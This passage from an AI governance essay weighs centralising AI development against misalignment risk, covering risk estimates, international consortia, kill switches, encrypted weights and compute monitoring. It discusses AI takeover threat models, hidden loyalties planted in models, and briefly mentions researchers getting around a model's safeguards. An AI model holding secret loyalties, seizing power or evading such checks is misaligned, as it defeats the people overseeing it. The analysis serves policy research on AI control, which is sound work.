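They favour a national effort if alignment is moderately difficult, because regulation may not make every company rigorous enough. If alignment is harder than that, a national project would have trouble verifying its own progress, especially during a race, and would face intense pressure to cut corners. They share the worry that starting such a project too early could set off an arms race.

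Martin and colleagues compare the three strategies as if all were possible and initially equally attractive, although they think cooperation would be the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. They also favour Strategic Advantage in some cases where alignment is easy but time is short. The break-even rule would not support that choice, because p is low if alignment is easy. They favour it in those cases because they are worried about misuse and hostile rivals, and anyone who shares those worries would have to add the harm avoided from both to the left side of the inequality.

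A more serious limitation is that their recommendations depend on the reader knowing how hard alignment is, and a government has to choose before it knows. If there is even a modest chance that alignment is very hard, an unnecessary moratorium may do less damage than an unnecessary race, but only if the moratorium also binds the less careful developers.

Extra time also loses value after a while, even under a successful agreement. In the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI as capable as the best human experts, then use it for about a decade of alignment research under tight security. Alexander gives several reasons why they could not wait much longer. Arms control treaties tend to break down. Either side might have hidden some of its chips, about 1.5% by the project's estimate, and could use them to train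 a dangerous system in secret. Eventually even an ordinary university could afford such training. The world would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent. If these reasons are sound, "middling difficulty" means that researchers can solve alignment within a decade or two, because this plan would also fail if the problem took a century.

### Which side of the threshold current estimates fall on

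Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and the median expert put the probability at 2% by 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks in 2030, and the median expert put the probability at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The rapid scenario is more relevant to decisions about centralising control, because an AI that is only a capable assistant could hardly defeat all human opposition.

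Other groups are much further apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, two groups of 11 people with strongly opposed views on AI debated it for two months in 2023. The sceptical group included nine "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference.

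AI safety researcher Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on what people do. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% under Plan A, in which international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. The estimate rises to 13% under Plan B, 20% under Plan C, and 45% under Plan D, in which a small team inside an AI company has little support and limited computing power. Under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort, it is 75%. A table in a comment by Charbel-Raphaël on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, weights each figure by the probability of its scenario. Plan D gets 45% of the weight and Plan A only 5%, which contributes to an overall risk of 38%.

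With the costs from the worked example, and assuming that centralising halves the risk, these estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Risk (p) | Gain (p × r) | Against a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 2023 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.1% | 0.0005 | Far too small |
| Median expert, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2% | 0.01 | Too small |
| Median expert, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 10% | 0.05 | Equal |
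| Concerned group, 2023 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 25% | 0.125 | Larger |
| Weighted average of five plans (Greenblatt) | 38% | 0.19 | Larger |

Forethought's researchers put the risk from misalignment below 10%, which would be under the threshold. Barnett and Scher would be far above it, because they expect loss of control by default. But they also think the danger of losing control is high under a national project, so they would not accept that such a project halves it.

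The median expert's figure for rapid progress falls exactly on the threshold by coincidence, because the threshold comes from invented numbers. The estimates also measure different things. The 2026 survey counts any catastrophe that AI directly causes, which can include misuse and accidents, so it may overstate the risk from misalignment. But it would not count a takeover in which most people survived.

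The median of expert risk estimates can be misleading when used to decide whether centralised control is worth its cost. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 2% and a tenth puts it at 60%, so that the median is 2% but the average is 7.8%. Anyone who considers all ten equally credible should use the average, because the benefit of centralising is proportional to the risk and the tenth expert may be right. A few very worried experts can therefore have a large effect on the result, and the average may overstate the risk if their estimates are less credible than the others.

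Greenblatt's figures also allow a rough estimate of r. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk from 45% to 7%, a reduction of 84%. With the other costs as before, the move would be worthwhile unless it added more than a 46% chance of entrenched bad rule. But the plans differ both in how seriously people take misalignment and in who controls development. A single project whose leaders cared mainly about winning could end up much like Plan D, with a small safety team and little time. The country would then have accepted the danger of entrenchment with almost no reduction in the risk of misalignment.

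### Does extinction outweigh everything else?

Giving overwhelming weight to the distant future lowers the break-even risk in the worked example only from 10% to 8%. A few years of delay becomes trivial, so c is practically zero, but the danger of entrenchment remains. Some people think preventing extinction outweighs every other consideration, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. The example doesn't support their conclusion that even a small risk of misalignment justifies drastic measures.

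Since a permanent tyranny would also cost humanity its future, appealing to the long term raises the stakes on both sides of the inequality. The argument for drastic measures then depends on L, and the break-even risk changes with it:

| How bad entrenched rule is, compared with the catastrophe (L) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 17% |

L depends partly on how long the regime would last. If only the very long term counts, and an entrenched regime has a one in ten chance of being permanent, L is about 0.1. Someone who expects even AI-backed dictatorships to collapse within a few centuries can therefore reasonably accept centralised control at quite a low level of risk. The threshold is several times higher for someone who expects them to last millions of years, or who thinks life under them could be worse than no life at all. People concerned mainly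 with those now alive may not find the regime's duration important after the first hundred years. They care whether life under it would be merely unfree or miserable.

The value of L also has to match the catastrophe that p describes. The 2026 survey asked about the death of more than 10% of humanity, which the species could survive and recover from, so it would be a mistake to multiply that probability by the loss from extinction. A permanent tyranny might be several times worse than such a disaster. If L were 5, the break-even risk would be 52%, far above the survey's 10%.

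### Objections to using probabilities at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation altogether. They recognise two sound ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can use records of similar events, such as car accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. An AI catastrophe has no history of similar events, and no precise theory describes how one would happen, so forecasters rely on personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past disasters and breakthroughs can offer qualitative lessons, but not numbers reliable enough to justify policy.

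Their objection applies to the whole inequality, not just to p. They think the effects of policy are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that nonproliferation might make a catastrophe more likely. If so, nobody knows whether r is positive. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that, for frontier AI, people cannot list all the events to which they would assign probabilities. The term c is supposed to cover "all other costs" of centralising, which may include some that nobody has thought of.

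Lohn proposes a way to express this ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Extrapolating from those sides would put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Your degree of "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because you have seen only one, and the "plausibility" is 4/6, because up to four sides could have one. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much you don't know, and it would disappear if you saw the other three sides.

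Two experts can give the same probability of AI catastrophe with very different amounts of evidence. One who says 25% may have strong evidence in both directions, with 25% certainty that a catastrophe will happen and 75% certainty that it will not. Another who says 25% may have almost no evidence, with 0.1% certainty that it will happen, 0.3% certainty that it will not, and ignorance about the rest. The first expert's belief (certainty that it will happen) and plausibility (100% minus certainty that it will not) are both 25%, clearly above a threshold of 10%. The second expert's belief is 0.1% and plausibility 99.7%, so the evidence does not show whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

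Lohn says that uncertainty about existential risk from AI is mostly ignorance of this kind. The practical advice is to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. More research before any irreversible decision would be very valuable for the second expert, while the first has much less to learn from it.

The inequality is still useful, because a government can also work backwards from it to find what it would have to believe for a proposal to make sense. For example, if a single project is likely to remove only a tenth of the risk and to add a 5% chance of entrenchment, its supporters must believe that the risk is at least 50%. They may well believe that, but then they should also explain why a project that leaves 90% of the danger in place is the right response. Using the inequality this way requires only rough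 ranges, and it exposes inconsistent beliefs.

### Robust policies and the bet on doing nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to choose robust policies rather than weigh probabilities. A robust policy is helpful, or at least harmless, even if its main assumptions are wrong. They also draw on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A single centralised project fails both tests because it assumes that AI is very dangerous. Many reasonable people disagree, and if they are right, the project will have concentrated power for no good reason.

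Alexander is much less worried about being wrong in this direction, writing that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". That might be true of a treaty under which two governments inspected each other's chips and found nothing alarming, but it is harder to believe of an agency with the power to forbid AI research, because such an agency might long outlast the reasons for it.

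But deciding not to centralise is also risky. It is the right choice if the risk from AI is small or if centralising would not have reduced it, but it could be disastrous otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), based on workshops with more than 300 participants, makes the general point that policymakers cannot avoid assumptions about where AI is heading and can only choose whether to state them openly. Even the leaders of a single project would need some estimate of the risk, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate team calculate the probability of catastrophe at each stage before the project continues.

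The principle about freedom can also support centralised control. Developers who build a system that might kill everyone expose other people to danger based on their own controversial belief that it is safe enough. People who reject that belief cannot opt out, so a state that leaves the developers alone is not neutral between the two groups.

A cautious decision-maker can compare the two choices without estimating p, the probability of the high-risk world, by looking at how much each could lose if it proved to be a mistake. In the original example, failing to centralise loses 0.20 in the high-risk world and centralising loses 0.04 in the moderate-risk world, so someone who wanted to avoid the larger regret would centralise. But if centralising removes only a tenth of the risk, it does no net good even in the high-risk world, and the only possible mistake is to centralise. The decision-maker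 therefore still needs some idea of r, the share of the risk that centralising removes.

Robustness can also favour strict policies. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends comparing plans by how many conditions each needs to succeed. By that standard, it argues, Barnett and Scher's analysis supports a halt, which depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. But this test takes a policy's assumptions about danger as true. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what happens if those assumptions are false, and a halt does badly by that measure.

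There is more agreement about resilience measures that would help in either case, such as research on risks and early warning systems. These measures might also change whether centralising is worthwhile. In the example, a single project would stop being worthwhile if they cut the remaining risk from 16% to 8%. They would help much less if alignment is out of reach, because better warnings and more research would not make a superintelligence safe to build. A government that had adopted all of them would still have to decide whether to seek a halt.

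## Can control be strong without resting with one actor?

Centralising control of AI is much easier to justify if it adds little danger of entrenched rule. Several proposals try to limit that danger by dividing authority over the most capable AI among governments, shareholders or companies, while still allowing somebody to slow development. But divided authority may be weaker, and if it removed less of the misalignment risk, that would offset some of the benefit of dividing it.

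### A project modelled on a satellite network

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States and its allies build AGI together. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that created the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell Intelsat's history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

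In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose to share one, mainly to win the goodwill of developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. After 60 days of deadlock on matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

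Intelsat covered the globe by 1969. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40%. American negotiators had expected to lose influence and accepted this in exchange for a quick start and control of the early decisions.

MacAskill's consortium would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's permission to use more than 10^27 computing operations to train a model, and would have to let inspectors verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI.

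The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train such models without permission nor attack members. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would follow equity, so the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the contractor, setting limits on the AI's values and deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), giving the allies a say over only a few decisions would make the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

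The requirement that six founders consent matters more than the requirement for two thirds of the votes. On paper, the founders together have 67% of the votes, so the United States would need nearly all of them, or some later members, to reach two thirds. But companies get no votes for their shares. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' votes counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two thirds without any ally. MacAskill's plain-English draft of the treaty mentions only the two-thirds requirement, so an ally negotiating over it would want the consent of six founders written in.

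MacAskill expects a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship better than one democracy, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and several would have to want it to turn a coalition into a dictatorship. Suppose there are nine founding countries, and each one's leader has an independent 10% chance of wanting absolute power. The chance that at least six of them do is then less than 1 in 10,000. The real chance would be higher, since allied countries can turn authoritarian at the same time for the same reasons. The calculation also applies only while the project still obeys its rules.

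### Could the allies restrain the United States?

MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the American government tries to take full control once the project has built AGI. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights so that unlocking them would take at least six founders acting together. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, encodes the key as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each country a different point on the curve. With a suitable curve, any six countries could combine their points to reconstruct it and find the key, but five could learn nothing about the key from theirs.

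Encryption protects a model only while nobody is using it. The chips can run the model only with decrypted weights, and half of those chips would be in the United States. Once the founders had agreed to run the model, American technicians might be able to copy it or disable the switches. Tamper-resistant hardware would make this harder.

The United States might also refuse kill switches, as MacAskill concedes in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his proposal. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. That would be a much weaker check. If the project had ten times the computing power of its nearest rival and the allies destroyed the half they owned, the United States would still have five times as much as the rival.

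Bostrom describes a switch that no single ally could misuse. Each country regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the chips keep working as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the project. This would make the switch more acceptable to Washington, but the allies would have to agree quickly in a crisis.

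US allies' strongest leverage may be their supply of chips and chipmaking machines. Forethought notes that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. It would depend on them less if it developed its own chip industry or already owned enough chips to build AGI.

The United States has broken a similar promise before. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, after the joint project had succeeded, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. A formal treaty would be more binding than that agreement, but under American law a later act of Congress can override it.

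MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's smaller members gained influence when they renegotiated, partly because everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. After AGI that lead might grow, and the allies would then renegotiate from a weaker position.

These safeguards could restrain an American government that valued its allies' trust or still needed their chips, but probably not one that had AGI and was determined to break the treaty. Even that government would have to break it openly, by seizing data centres or ignoring a vote. That would alert other countries and American courts and soldiers, whereas abuse inside a secret national project might not.

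The plan would slow a race by ending separate frontier projects among its members and paying other countries to stay out. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the project. MacAskill also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, so that it can build a big lead and then slow down. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in return for more control over the final stages. But if China stayed outside and could keep up, the project would face much the same race as an American one.

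If the risk proves small, the members will have given up competition at the frontier and accepted slower decisions for little benefit. By January 2026 MacAskill had himself become more hesitant, according to Forethought. He thought it more likely than before that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment, and that AI improving its own software would speed up progress less than he had expected.

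### Companies that the whole world can own

Bostrom would rather build on existing company law than create a new international organisation. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world can buy their shares. The host government regulates the companies, and can block a dangerous product or stop development until they meet its safety standards. But it promises not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

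A risky plan would therefore need the approval of both the company and the government, whereas a national project would need only the government's. The strength of the company's veto depends on how the government treats a refusal, and the Pentagon's response to Anthropic shows that it can make refusing very expensive. Bostrom recognises that AGI companies, with their huge profits and few employees, would be tempting targets for nationalisation. He hopes that politicians and wealthy people who own shares would defend the companies' independence.

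He also argues that the model would be less unequal than an American national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything.

Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned the national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the Lorenz curve of ownership would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 100%. The area under the curve would be 0.5 × 0.042 = 0.021, giving a Gini coefficient of 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96. Bostrom's rough estimate for worldwide stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, slightly above the 0.89 for all wealth because financial assets are more concentrated.

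Both figures are extremely high, and they describe ownership better than power. A shareholder with 51% of the votes can outvote everyone else, but the coefficient counts that person as having about half of the total. Bostrom also suggests that a company could issue shares carrying different numbers of votes, such as 1, 10 or 1,000. A founder whose 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of the company would have 91% of the votes if all the other shares carried one vote. Even with ordinary shares, fund managers often vote on behalf of investors. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in companies in the S&P 500, a leading index of American shares.

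The figure for the national project understates how concentrated power would be, because it assumes that every American would have equal influence. If a president and a few officials made the decisions, the coefficient for control would be almost exactly 1. The comparison also leaves out taxes on the companies' profits, which could benefit people who own no shares.

Owning shares might make foreign governments a little less eager to race or to sabotage the leading company, but Bostrom does not expect it to make America's rivals abandon their own AI efforts at present. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Several companies would keep racing each other unless regulation slowed them. A single company could pause more easily, but the government would first have to suppress or merge its competitors, which would create a single project under private ownership.

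The version with several companies is close to how the industry already works, so it would do little harm if AI proved fairly safe. It is weakest if the danger is large and progress is fast. In that case, Bostrom expects that ordinary regulation could not keep up and that much would depend on the judgement of the individuals in charge. He suggests closer ties between company and government, such as officials working inside the company, but these would make the two less independent of each other.

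### Splitting up the work of building a model

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, until recently the most expensive stage, a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Later training turns it into something useful, such as a chatbot or a programming assistant. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

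In Tom Davidson's version, a single project would pre-train the base model, and more than five companies would compete to sell products built on it. The project could not sell products itself, charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. No other Western organisation could increase the computing power it used for pre-training, so there would be no race at that stage. If the risk proved small, customers would still have a choice of products, but they would lose the variety of competing base models.

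The project would still be very powerful, because it would have every new model first. It would also need to train AI agents that do AI research, which are among the most useful systems for getting further ahead. A hidden loyalty inserted during pre-training might survive in all the companies' products. Much recent progress has come from later stages of training, so the companies might race on those stages instead. Davidson says more work is needed on whether anyone could reliably limit such a project's power.

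### Several developers under common rules

Governments could instead leave several developers in place and require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought proposes further rules to stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best one, and sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold each year, buyers would never be more than about a year behind.

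These rules would make it harder for one company to become unbeatable, but they could make a race worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions, so governments would also need to limit the speed of every developer. And if alignment is very hard, selling the weights of powerful models gives more people the chance to make a fatal mistake.

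The number of developers matters too. In the online discussion of Forethought's note on a single Western project, Davidson later became more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

The regulator could favour one company or punish another, though it would have no models of its own. If AI proved less dangerous than feared, the main drawbacks would be delays and paperwork, and a later government could relax the rules without rebuilding an industry.

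### Safeguards inside a single project

If a government merges the projects anyway, it can still divide authority within the merged project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for an American project, including a civilian board with binding authority under an act of Congress. Its members would be technical experts, and the president could appoint them much as presidents appoint the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The Senate confirms the nuclear board's five members, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

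The technical teams would have to convince the AI project's board that a model was safe before training it, using it internally or giving it access to new systems. Each step would need a supermajority. If that meant four votes on a board of five, any two members could stop the project. If the evidence was inconclusive, the project would have to wait.

Junior staff could also stop a training run at once if they saw something alarming, just as workers on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, and eventually from the board. An internal audit team would examine the safety methods, and staff who disagreed with a technical decision could take their case anonymously to an independent panel through a representative.

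These measures deal mainly with misalignment. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal largely leaves out the concentration of power, though it recommends planning for an attempted coup by people inside the project, which "may require emergency shutdowns or military intervention". That could work against rogue managers, but it would not help if the president were behind the coup, because the president commands the armed forces and would have appointed the board.

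The safeguards could also slow the project greatly. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a watertight safety case for a model far more capable than today's, and accepts that following the rules would delay AGI. That delay is the purpose of the rules in a high-risk world, but in a moderate-risk world it would leave the country with both a monopoly and a long wait. Its leaders would also be under pressure to weaken the rules if a foreign rival was catching up.

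| Design | Who decides | What slows a race | Who could abuse it | Cost if the risk is small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The US on most matters; major decisions also need allies | One project for all members, and rewards for countries that stay out | The US government | Slower decisions, less innovation |
| Open global investment with several companies | Executives and shareholders, within government rules | Mostly regulation | Controlling shareholders, executives or the host government | Low |
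| Pre-training project | The project and its overseers | Only one Western developer of base models | Anyone able to hide a loyalty in the base model | Less variety in base models |
| Several developers under common rules | The regulator and the companies | Limits on training and speed | The regulator, or a company that evades it | Delays and paperwork |
| National project with internal safeguards | The president and the board | No domestic rivals, and compulsory checkpoints | The president or the project's leaders | A monopoly and long delays |

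### Would the checks survive a large gain in power?

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become hugely powerful. According to Forethought, they have not seen a plan for preventing this that they consider close to robust enough.

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill suggests that if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build AGI might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other country, and so become a world government in practice. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, for how long, and how far the project can manage without outsiders.

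A private company would be the easiest to restrain, because its own government starts with far more physical force and can take it over. No domestic authority could do the same to a government's project, although foreign states could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment. An international coalition would be even harder for outsiders to restrain, since it would include many of the strongest states and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill nevertheless prefers a coalition to a single government, because if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It is therefore especially important that the members can restrain one another in practice.

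Outside checks, such as kill switches, chip supplies and shareholder influence, work only while the project needs something from the outsiders who hold them. A project with enough chips, a copy of the weights and AI that can replace its staff may need very little. So these checks are strongest early on, and outsiders have to notice a violation and act on it before the project can do without them.

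Another answer is to build the check into the AI. MacAskill's draft treaty would let the members require that the AI not be loyal to any single country or person. If the AI refused to help anyone overthrow the project's rules, this check would become stronger as the AI took over more of the work. But outsiders would need to confirm that the refusal had no hidden exceptions, as with any AI trained to refuse to help with a coup. Hadshar and Davidson want more research on preventing secret loyalties, and that research would be useful under any of these designs.

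Governments could also stop the gap from becoming so large, for instance with Forethought's rules on sharing models. This seems to me the most convincing answer, because it doesn't rely on a project obeying rules it has become strong enough to break. But it gives up some of what centralising was meant to achieve, since a leader whose rivals are always close behind has less room to pause. That loss matters more if misalignment is more dangerous.

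### Why Forethought's researchers reach different conclusions

MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, while Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single Western project. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they are comparing different things. (Hadshar also helped to edit MacAskill's proposal.)

MacAskill's case for an international project is strongest when the alternative is an American government project. An international project would make dictatorship less likely, be more legitimate and perhaps have a larger lead. It would also be more feasible than a project run by the United Nations. But in Forethought's comparison with well-regulated private companies, it would bring less racing and better security, but also more concentrated power and less innovation. MacAskill's main hesitations are about this comparison.

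Hadshar and Davidson ask whether the West should have one AI project or several. They think regulation could control much of the racing between companies, and they see less to gain from a monopoly because they think the risk from misalignment is fairly low. Someone could consistently prefer several well-regulated companies to an international project, and an international project to an American one.

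Researchers still disagree about whether the private option would last. MacAskill expects that if a company came close to building AGI, its government would probably step in and set up its own project hastily and without allies. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project is plausible but not inevitable. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. If MacAskill is right about how governments would react, the choice may be between a national project and an international one, and his plan looks much better. If several companies can survive under strong rules, the case for merging them is weaker, unless the risk of misalignment is so high that even a well-regulated race is too dangerous.

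## Can strong powers be held in reserve until the danger is clear?

If drastic control of AI is justified only when the risk is high, a government could prepare that control now and use it only if evidence showed that the risk was high. If AI proved fairly safe, the government would avoid most of the harm of a monopoly or a halt. People who disagree about the size of the risk might also accept this plan more easily than immediate control, because they would only have to agree on what to do if the risk proved high.

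The worked example behind the break-even risk gives an idea of what such a reserve might be worth. In that example, centralising brings a net gain of 0.20 in the high-risk world and a net loss of 0.04 in the moderate-risk world. A government that gives the high-risk world a one-in-six probability therefore gains nothing on average by centralising at once. Suppose it prepares the powers instead. Keeping them ready adds a 1% chance of entrenched rule, at a cost of 0.008, and false alarms lead the government to centralise in 10% of moderate-risk worlds. If t is the chance that it acts in time in a high-risk world, the reserve is worth having when

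(1/6) × t × 0.20 > (5/6) × 10% × 0.04 + 0.008

which means when t is above 34%. If the government thinks the two worlds equally likely, centralising at once is worth 0.08, and the reserve does better only if t is above 90%. So the case for holding powers back depends heavily on how much warning people can expect, and it weakens as the high-risk world becomes more likely.

### Bostrom's doubts about waiting

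In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that some future invention may devastate any civilisation without very strong policing and global governance. He doubts that the warning would be long enough to put these in place. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. Scrapping most of their weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Agreements take time because diplomats have to explain why they are needed, answer objections, settle the terms and build the institutions, and one country may change its mind while another is still being persuaded.

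A danger might become obvious only shortly before it is too late to act, or even afterwards if people can plausibly deny it until the end. Bostrom thinks that if somebody published the recipe for a weapon that anyone can make, there might be only hours or days of warning. No state could build a reliable surveillance system in that time.

Bostrom's compromise is to build the capacity for surveillance and interception in advance, but to use it far below its full extent. He admits that even this would bring some of the harm of full use. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined a law that put cameras in every home and let the police switch them on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would be a powerful tool for anyone who later wanted to misuse them. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts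 that building one is risky even if nobody intends to use its full powers.

As a safeguard, he suggests that the system should need permission from several independent parties and show each official only the information the task requires. The number of permissions required matters a great deal. Suppose five parties hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the system and a 90% chance of agreeing to use it in a real emergency. If all five must agree, abuse is practically impossible, but the system fails to start in 41% of emergencies. If any three are enough, it starts in 99% of emergencies, and the chance of abuse is still below 1%.

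Those figures hold only if the parties decide independently. Bostrom notes that in August 1991, the plotters who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear attack.

Bostrom also gives a reason to prepare early that doesn't depend on speed. He expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. A government that builds its system in calm times has time to include safeguards, so it might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism by making a harsher crash programme unnecessary. That only helps if the safeguards survive the crisis, when frightened people will want to remove them.

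### The Off Switch

Barnett and Scher apply the same idea to AI with their "Off Switch", which states would build before deciding whether to halt. They want a halt eventually, but argue that people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want the switch too, because its monitoring would also help against terrorists and AI that upsets the balance between states.

Inspectors would mainly monitor specialised chips and the data centres that house them. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher left open how much computing power inspectors would need to watch once a halt began. Later that year their institute proposed an answer in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill's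 consortium would require permission. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Running at a typical 40% of their maximum speed, 16 of these chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use to someone trying to break the limit.

Counting chips intrudes much less on daily life than putting cameras in homes. But 16 H100s cost only about half a million dollars in 2025, so inspectors would have to visit many universities and small companies as well as the leading developers. The draft treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. To enforce that ban, governments would have to watch researchers as well as machines, which is closer to the surveillance Bostrom describes than "Off Switch" suggests.

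Barnett and Scher write that humanity should be able to stop AI development "if or when it decides to do so". Humanity has no procedure for making that decision, so in practice it would fall to the governments of the countries with the most chips. Those governments would also have to judge when researchers understood AI well enough for the halt to end. Barnett and Scher's agenda treats how to stop the enforcers from becoming authoritarian in the meantime as an open question.

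The design of a shutdown power affects how easily someone could abuse it. A government that can only stop all frontier training has to stop its own projects too, so it gains little from a false alarm. If it can shut down a single company, it can use that power to punish or intimidate the company. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives AI developers reason to take that possibility seriously.

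### Do emergency powers lapse?

Holding strong powers in reserve won't avoid the harms of centralised control in a moderate-risk world if the government never gives the powers up after a false alarm. *Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. For a country with a 4% chance of decline in an ordinary year, that would mean a 7% chance.

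Some of this difference may have other causes. A crisis bad enough to justify an emergency can damage democracy by itself, and a leader who already means to dismantle democracy has good reason to declare an emergency. The second possibility is still a problem for powers held in reserve, because the people most eager to use them may be the least suitable.

Rules that make powers expire don't always work. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American state of emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019.

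Governments also find new uses for old powers. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in 1933 to close the country's banks. The Defense Production Act, which a president might use to create a single AI project, dates from the Korean War.

One restriction on AI ended quickly but affected more people than its terms required. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted them later the same month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

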